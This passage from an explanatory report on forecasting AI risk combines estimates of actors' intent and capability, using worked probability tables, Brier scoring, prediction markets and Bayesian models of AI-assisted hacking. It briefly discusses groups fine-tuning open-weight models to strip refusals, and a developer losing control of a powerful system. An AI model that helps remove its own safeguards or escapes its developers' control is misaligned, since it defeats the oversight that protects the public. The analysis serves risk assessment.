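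Ruling out criminals is risky. Banerjee and Aarne describe how criminals could profit by tilting a model's financial advice and trading ahead of the people who follow it, though they think the difficulty outweighs the likely return. A state could also hire a gang, which would then have the state's motive as well as its own skills. Banerjee and Aarne also give their ratings in words rather than numbers, so nobody could later score them as Miller scored the nuclear estimates. But readers can dispute each step of their reasoning, whereas a list of attackers by skill provides no reason to expect one to attempt this harm and another not to.

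### A group with an altered open-weight model

If five people download a strong open-weight model and train it to stop refusing harmful requests, an analysis of their capability alone leads to quite different conclusions about them than one that includes their intent.

#### Capability only

An analyst who ignores motive starts by asking whether the group could do this, and it almost certainly could. Zhang ranks directly changing a model's weights in the second-highest tier of technical skill, but the group doesn't need that skill if someone else has already published an altered copy.

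The analyst then asks what the altered model could do. OpenAI tested this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, by training a copy to be as dangerous as it could. On questions about practical laboratory problems, according to Zhang, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, OpenAI's best closed model at the time. Rival open-weight models did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance. OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release could add some new biological capability, but the company judged the addition small compared with what other open-weight models already offered and went ahead.

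The result is worrying but incomplete, because the trials with novices showed that answering questions is much easier than doing laboratory work. A capability-only analyst would assume that some group will try, and would advise against release if the altered model could bring that group close to a weapon. But refusing to release one more model achieves little if similar ones are already public.

#### With intent

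An analyst who considers motive wants to know who the five people are. They might be hobbyists who dislike refusals, researchers studying safety, a fraud gang or an apocalyptic cell. Altering the model is weak evidence of harmful intent, since all of these groups do it. Threats, contact with violent groups or attempts to buy dangerous materials would be better evidence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the altered model gives any small group a 2% chance of making a biological weapon if it tries. A capability-only analyst would give the fraud gang and the apocalyptic cell the same rating. If one such gang in 10,000 would try, the gang's chance of making a weapon is 0.0002%. If the cell has an even chance of trying, its chance of making one is 1%, or 5,000 times as high. The gang is still dangerous because it will almost certainly use the model for fraud, which an analyst who considers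 only the worst thing the model can do could miss.

The estimate for the cell is much less reliable than the precise figures suggest. Investigators might put its chance of trying anywhere from 5% to 90%, and its members could change their minds within weeks. But even 5% is 500 times the gang's figure, so a very large error would not change the ranking.

#### Who has to decide

The developer has to decide about release before any of the five people has downloaded the model, and it can't choose who will. It therefore needs only a rough estimate of intent, which is how likely it is that somebody will eventually want to cause the harm in question. On Bostrom's argument, that is likely enough to plan for when the harm is mass killing with an easy tool. For secret loyalty or a complicated state-scale project, the developer needs a more careful estimate, because far fewer actors have both the reason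 and the means.

Once a model is public, police and intelligence agencies can't take it back, and thousands of groups could be using it. The agencies have to decide which few groups to watch, and a ranking by capability would be almost useless because the model has made the groups' abilities more alike. As a dangerous ability spreads, a forecast about any particular group depends more on what that group wants.

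## How are the two estimates combined into a forecast?

For each actor, an analyst multiplies the chance that it tries by the chance that it succeeds if it tries, then combines the results across actors. The arithmetic takes a few minutes, but defining the question and working out how the actors' chances depend on one another take much longer.

### A procedure in seven steps

1. Name the system and the deadline. Say what the AI must be able to do, how anyone will check, and whether a stolen or downloaded copy counts as building it.
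2. List the actors. Name the important ones, group the others into classes, and add an "unlisted" class for actors that nobody has thought of.
3. Estimate the chance that each actor tries before the deadline, after deciding what counts as trying, such as spending a certain sum.
4. Estimate the chance that each actor succeeds by the deadline if it tries, allowing for the staff and equipment that a serious effort would bring.
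5. Look for links between the estimates, such as a single model that many groups would all use.
6. Multiply the two estimates for each actor and combine the results.
7. Write down every number, with the date and the reasons, so that somebody can score it later.

Forecasting questions are often badly worded. On Manifold, a market where people bet play money, *Will China or the US announce 'AGI' first?* resolves as "yes" if either country announces AGI. We therefore can't infer from its price of 60% which country would be first, and only three people had traded on it. Questions about announcements can also mislead, because a company might announce AGI to promote its products. *Forecasting AGI* argues that the price of a bet on OpenAI announcing AGI probably overestimates the chance of OpenAI achieving it.

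The forecast includes an unlisted class because lists leave actors out. In 1960 the National Planning Association's list of possible nuclear states omitted Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) asked forecasters about a contest on abstract puzzles. The crowd gave OpenAI 29%, Google 17%, and all the organisations not named in the question 28% combined. One of the unnamed organisations won. The contest's rules asked winners to license their work openly, so the leading companies probably had little reason to enter. A forecaster who had considered motive separately might have given those companies lower probabilities.

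Some prediction markets have no category for unlisted actors. On Kalshi, traders can bet on which company's model will top a coding ranking on 31 December 2026. The Taiwanese news report *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (商傳媒, 2026) explains that all nine contracts become worthless if a company without a contract wins. A panel of eight experts put the chance of that at 9.5%. In August, the fifth-place model came from Abacus.AI, which had no contract.

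### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to forecast whether, by the end of 2030, anyone will have an AI system that can do the whole job of an AI researcher. Firm A is almost certain to try and has an even chance of succeeding. State B has the chips and the researchers but little interest. Another 1,000 small groups might steal such a system or adapt a downloaded one, and either would count.

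| Actor | Tries | Succeeds if it tries | Builds it | If everyone is ten times as able | If everyone is ten times as willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 90% | 50% | 45% | 90% | 50% |
| State B | 10% | 90% | 9% | 10% | 90% |
| 1,000 small groups | 1% each | 0.05% each | 0.5% for the class | 4.9% for the class | 4.9% for the class |
| At least one actor | | | 50% | 91% | 95% |

Each small group has a chance of 0.01 × 0.0005, or one in 200,000. Across 1,000 groups this comes to about 0.5%.

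Adding the chances for A, B and the class gives 0.545, the expected number of builders. The chance that at least one of them builds the system is lower, because A and B might both build it. To get that chance, an analyst multiplies the chances that each one fails (0.55 × 0.91 × 0.995 = 0.498) and subtracts the result from one, which gives 50%. The difference is small here, but when everyone is ten times as able, the sum reaches 1.05, which can't be a probability.

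The fifth column multiplies every actor's chance of success by ten, up to a maximum of 100%, as better AI assistance might. The small groups' chance of building dangerous AI rises almost tenfold. State B's rises only from 9% to 10%, because B was already likely to succeed and lacks only the motive. If every actor were instead ten times as likely to try, B's chance would rise from 9% to 90%, while A's would rise by only five points. It is therefore more useful to follow politics in B and technical progress in A. The small groups lack both motive and capability, so a tenfold rise in either has the same effect on them.

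Firm A still accounts for most of the total in the fifth column, even though the small groups' chance rose by a much larger factor. Whether that makes A the bigger worry depends on what each actor would do with the system. If the danger is that A loses control of the system, the analyst has to multiply A's 45% by the chance that control fails. The small groups' 0.5% might deserve more attention if most of them wanted the system to hurt people.

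The example also leaves out unlisted actors of A's kind, such as a hedge fund that decides to found an AI laboratory. Giving that class a 5% chance of building the system would raise the chance that somebody builds it from 50% to 53%.

Analysts should also be wary of using a middle guess for a number they hardly know. Suppose an analyst thinks each small group's chance of success is equally likely to be 0.005% or 0.5%. The table uses 0.05%, which is ten times the lower figure and a tenth of the higher one. But the class's chance would be about 0.05% in the first case and 4.9% in the second, so the right forecast is the average, about 2.5%. That is five times the table's figure for the class.

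### When the chances are linked

The table assumes that the 1,000 groups succeed or fail independently, but many would download the same model, so they would tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody publishes a model strong enough for small groups to use. Each group that tries has a 5% chance of succeeding if the model is published and no chance if it isn't. A group that tries still has a 0.05% chance of success on average, but the chance that at least one group builds the system falls from 0.50% to 0.39%.

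This is less reassuring than it looks, because the risk has only become more concentrated. If the model is released, the chance that at least one group succeeds rises to 39%, a hundred times the earlier forecast. An analyst who had treated the groups as independent would not have known to watch for the release.

Links also change the effect of better tools. Suppose the published model gave each group that tried a 50% chance instead of 5%. The expected number of successful groups would rise tenfold, as before, but the chance of at least one success would rise only to about 1%, because the model would still have a 1% chance of appearing. If it did appear, about five groups would succeed. Treating the groups as independent would instead give a 4.9% chance of at least one success and make five successes almost impossible.

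#### When wanting and being able go together

An analyst can also go wrong by multiplying the average willingness of a class by its average ability. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 groups are skilled and each has a 5% chance of succeeding if it tries, while the rest have no chance. The average ability is again 0.05%. If about ten of the 1,000 groups will try, the forecast for the class depends on how many of those ten are skilled.

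| How likely each skilled group is to try | Chance that at least one group builds the system |
|---|---|
| 0.1%, less than the others | 0.05% |
| 1%, the same as the others | 0.5% |
| 20%, much more than the others | 9.6% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.5% in every row, which is ten times too high in the top row and about nineteen times too low in the bottom one. Estimating the chance of success only for the groups that would try, written P(succeeds | tries), corrects the error.

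Motive and capability can be positively or negatively correlated. Personalist regimes were keener than other states to get nuclear weapons but worse at building them. On the other hand, groups that expect to fail may not try, so those that do try may be more capable than average. If better tools made the 1,000 groups ten times as capable and this doubled the share willing to try, the chance that at least one succeeds would rise to 9.5%, compared with 4.9% if that share stayed the same.

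Actors also react to one another. If State B would try only after seeing Firm A succeed, and still had time to finish, B's chance of building the system could remain 9% without raising the chance that somebody builds it. Leaving out the small groups, the chance that somebody builds it would then be 45% instead of 50%. But the chance that both A and B build it would rise from 4% to 9%, which matters if the worry is a race.

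It isn't feasible to estimate every possible link, so it helps to find the few that matter most. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to do this for the debate about AI risk. They asked experts to build simplified Bayesian networks from forecasting questions whose answers would be especially informative. In the example above, the obvious question is whether anyone will publish a strong enough model.

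### Why forecasters should use numbers

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military chiefs agreed privately that the plan had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, uses this story to introduce a large test of whether numerical probabilities work better than verbal ones.

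Friedman and colleagues analysed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 political questions between 2011 and 2015, in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They rounded each forecaster's percentage to the middle of a wider band, to imitate an analyst who uses a phrase instead of a number, and then recalculated the Brier scores. The table shows how much worse the scores became on average. The superforecasters were the best 2% of participants each year.

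| Rounded to imitate | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases such as "we judge that" (two bands) | 31% worse | 562% worse |
| Low, moderate or high confidence (three bands) | 12% worse | 236% worse |
| The official US scale of seven phrases | 0.7% worse | 6.1% worse |

Precise numbers therefore carry information, and the best forecasters lose the most accuracy from rounding. The percentage losses for superforecasters are so large partly because their errors were small to begin with. Ordinary forecasters lose very little accuracy from using the official seven-phrase scale instead of numbers.

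The study has limits as a guide to AI forecasts. On average, people made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed, so the study can't show whether precision helps over five or ten years. At the extremes of the scale, rounding into seven equal bands slightly improved ordinary forecasters' scores on the typical question, though it worsened them on average. Everyone in the tournament gave numbers, so the study also can't show whether giving numbers makes people think more carefully.

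Even so, phrases work poorly for this subject because many of the probabilities are tiny. The lowest phrase on the official scale, "remote", covers everything up to 5%, so it would describe the small groups in the worked example both before and after their chance rose from 0.5% to 4.9%.

#### Scoring the two estimates separately

A single Brier score for the combined forecast can hide which estimate was wrong. The 45% forecast scores 0.20 (lower is better) whether Firm A tries and fails or never tries. Scoring the two estimates separately shows the difference. If A tries and fails, the 90% estimate that it would try scores 0.01 and the 50% estimate that it would succeed scores 0.25. If A never tries, the 90% estimate scores 0.81, and there is no outcome against which to score the 50% estimate. This is one reason Miller's Brier scores for the American nuclear estimates, which covered whether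 states would pursue the bomb, are a poor measure of how well analysts judged the states' ability.

It takes many forecasts of rare events to tell good estimates from bad ones. If an analyst gives 60 unrelated classes a 5% chance each and none of them builds anything, the estimates were probably too high, because there would be less than a 5% chance of that result if they were right. If the analyst had given each class a 0.5% chance and been right, there would be a 74% chance of that result.

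### Who will be first?

Most published forecasts that name actors estimate each one's chance of being the first to reach some level of AI. These chances add up to 100%, so they can't be compared directly with each actor's chance of reaching that level by a deadline. An actor that is very unlikely to be first may still be very likely to get there eventually.

Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), a question on a forecasting website, had Alphabet (Google's parent company) at 34.6%, OpenAI at 21.2% and Anthropic at 18.2%. By June 2026 the forecast was 33.1% for Alphabet, 26.4% for Anthropic, 21.6% for OpenAI and 10.5% for "Other". Forecasters give each company a single probability that doesn't separate motive from capability. Little information is lost for these three companies, because all of them plainly want to build AGI and the disagreement is over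 who can do it soonest. The question stays open until the end of 2075, so its forecasts may not be scored for a long time.

The single number is more of a problem for actors whose motive is in doubt. In November 2025, traders on Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* gave governments a 9% chance, and universities, non-profits and independent researchers 0.7% combined. The 9% could mean that governments probably won't try, or that they will try but probably lose to the companies, and each case would have different warning signs. If nobody reaches human-level AGI by 2030, the market will pay out on whoever has made the most progress, so the prices also reflect who traders expect to be ahead by then.

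#### Would the US government build it?

For *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy to assume that the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold appears in the United States by the end of 2035. The group then estimated the chance that a government-led project would build it. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when development started and stopped and also acquired the finished model.

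The average answer was 34%, with an average 90% range of 11% to 61%. The policy experts (40%) thought it more likely than the forecasters did (28%). The group also divided the total by type of project: 14% for a consortium of laboratories, 9% for a single private contractor, 4% for a government laboratory, 4% for nationalising a company and 3% for legally compelling one. This allowed a check on consistency, and for seven of the eleven people the parts matched the total exactly.

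Anderson-Samways and Delaney also gave the participants base rates from 35 American innovations. The government had led 78% of megaprojects but only 23% of notable AI developments. Weighting five groups of innovations equally put the government's share at 59%. The participants leaned towards the AI record or towards their own judgment, and discussion changed their minds very little.

Motive and capability appear only in the participants' reasons. Some thought that fear of China would push the government to act, which concerns motive. Others doubted that it would act fast enough or find the money, which also concerns capability. The 34% is also conditional on such an AI first appearing in the United States by 2035. If the chance of that were 60%, an invented figure, the overall chance of a government-led project building it would be about 20%. Nobody can score the forecast unless such an AI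 first appears in the United States by the deadline.

#### Scenarios and surveys

Scenario studies describe one possible future in detail, so they usually include both what actors want and what they can do. They seldom attach a probability to each step, which makes them hard to score, but readers can still check them against events. The best known is AI 2027, published in April 2025. According to the summary in TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 Scenario* (2025), China sends all its new AI chips to one development zone by 2026, giving the zone about 10% of the world's AI compute. China as a whole has about a tenth of the world's compute, but competing companies still control much of it. The scenario was therefore about right on China's capability but, so far, wrong about the state's willingness to pool that compute.

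Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports on a Council on Foreign Relations survey that covers only capability. The survey collected 362 responses from foreign policy specialists between April and June 2026. For 2035, 46% expected the ability to build frontier AI to stay with two or three actors, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens. Few chose a middle position. The survey had no question about how many of those dozens would want to build frontier AI, and the early nuclear forecasts had the same gap.

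#### The forecasts that have scores

Most forecasts that people have been able to score are about rankings a few weeks or months ahead. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* asked about a popular leaderboard on 14 November 2025. The final crowd forecast gave Google 93%, and Google won, for a Brier score of 0.001 averaged over the six possible answers. The crowd's forecast for the puzzle contest scores 0.093 by the same method, only a little better than the 0.122 from giving all seven answers equal chances.

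A leaderboard changes slowly and everyone can see it, so the crowd's success in predicting it is weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2035. The Kalshi contract on coding will soon provide a slightly harder test. In August its traders gave Anthropic close to 60%, while the expert panel gave Anthropic 35% and OpenAI 36.7%, according to 商傳媒. Readers can check which forecast was closer after 31 December.

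### Bayesian network models of cyber risk

Models of AI-assisted hacking use the most detailed version of this arithmetic. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Each estimates expected yearly damage by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

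An attack succeeds only if every step in it works, so the models break the chance of success into steps. Experts estimate the chance of each step assuming the attacker has completed the one before, because an attacker who has done so is probably skilled. In a hypothetical attack with five unrelated steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the overall chance would be about 3%. If completing the first step meant a 90% chance at each of the others, the overall chance would be about 33%.

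The models also account for links between factors. Several estimates depend on the same measure of how well AI does on a hacking test, so they change together as AI improves. Each simulation run takes all its numbers from one expert. This keeps a pessimist's high estimates together, so the results show how bad things would be if the pessimist were right.

The weak point is motive, which Murray and colleagues don't estimate separately. They treat intent as following from the type of attacker and attack, since a ransomware gang wants money and an intelligence service wants secrets. Their estimate of the number of attackers combines how many people have that intent with how many are able to attack. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than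 about the chances of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 100% while a quantity has no upper limit.

For the other eight models, an AI system simulated the experts. It also made estimates for the ransomware model, where its figures for quantities were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. In the models, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues warn that these results are not predictions, and the models don't include detailed responses by defenders. Nobody has scored the models, though the ransomware model could in principle be compared with later records of attacks if victims reported the attacks.

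*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also recommends Bayesian networks. A network can combine tests of model ability, which many companies base their thresholds on, with other evidence, such as how attackers behave, and an analyst can update it as new evidence arrives. The paper illustrates the method with phishing but gives no forecast that could be scored.

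These models would be more useful if they separately estimated how many people are able to attack and what share of them are willing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2,000 people have the skill for some kind of attack and 5% of them carry it out, which makes 100 attackers. A new AI tool then raises the number of able people to 20,000. The original 2,000 may have learned the skill partly because they wanted to use it, while most of the newcomers simply have the tool, so a smaller share of the newcomers may attack. If that share is only 0.5%, the total is 190 attackers, whereas a model that kept the share at 5% for everyone would predict 1,000.
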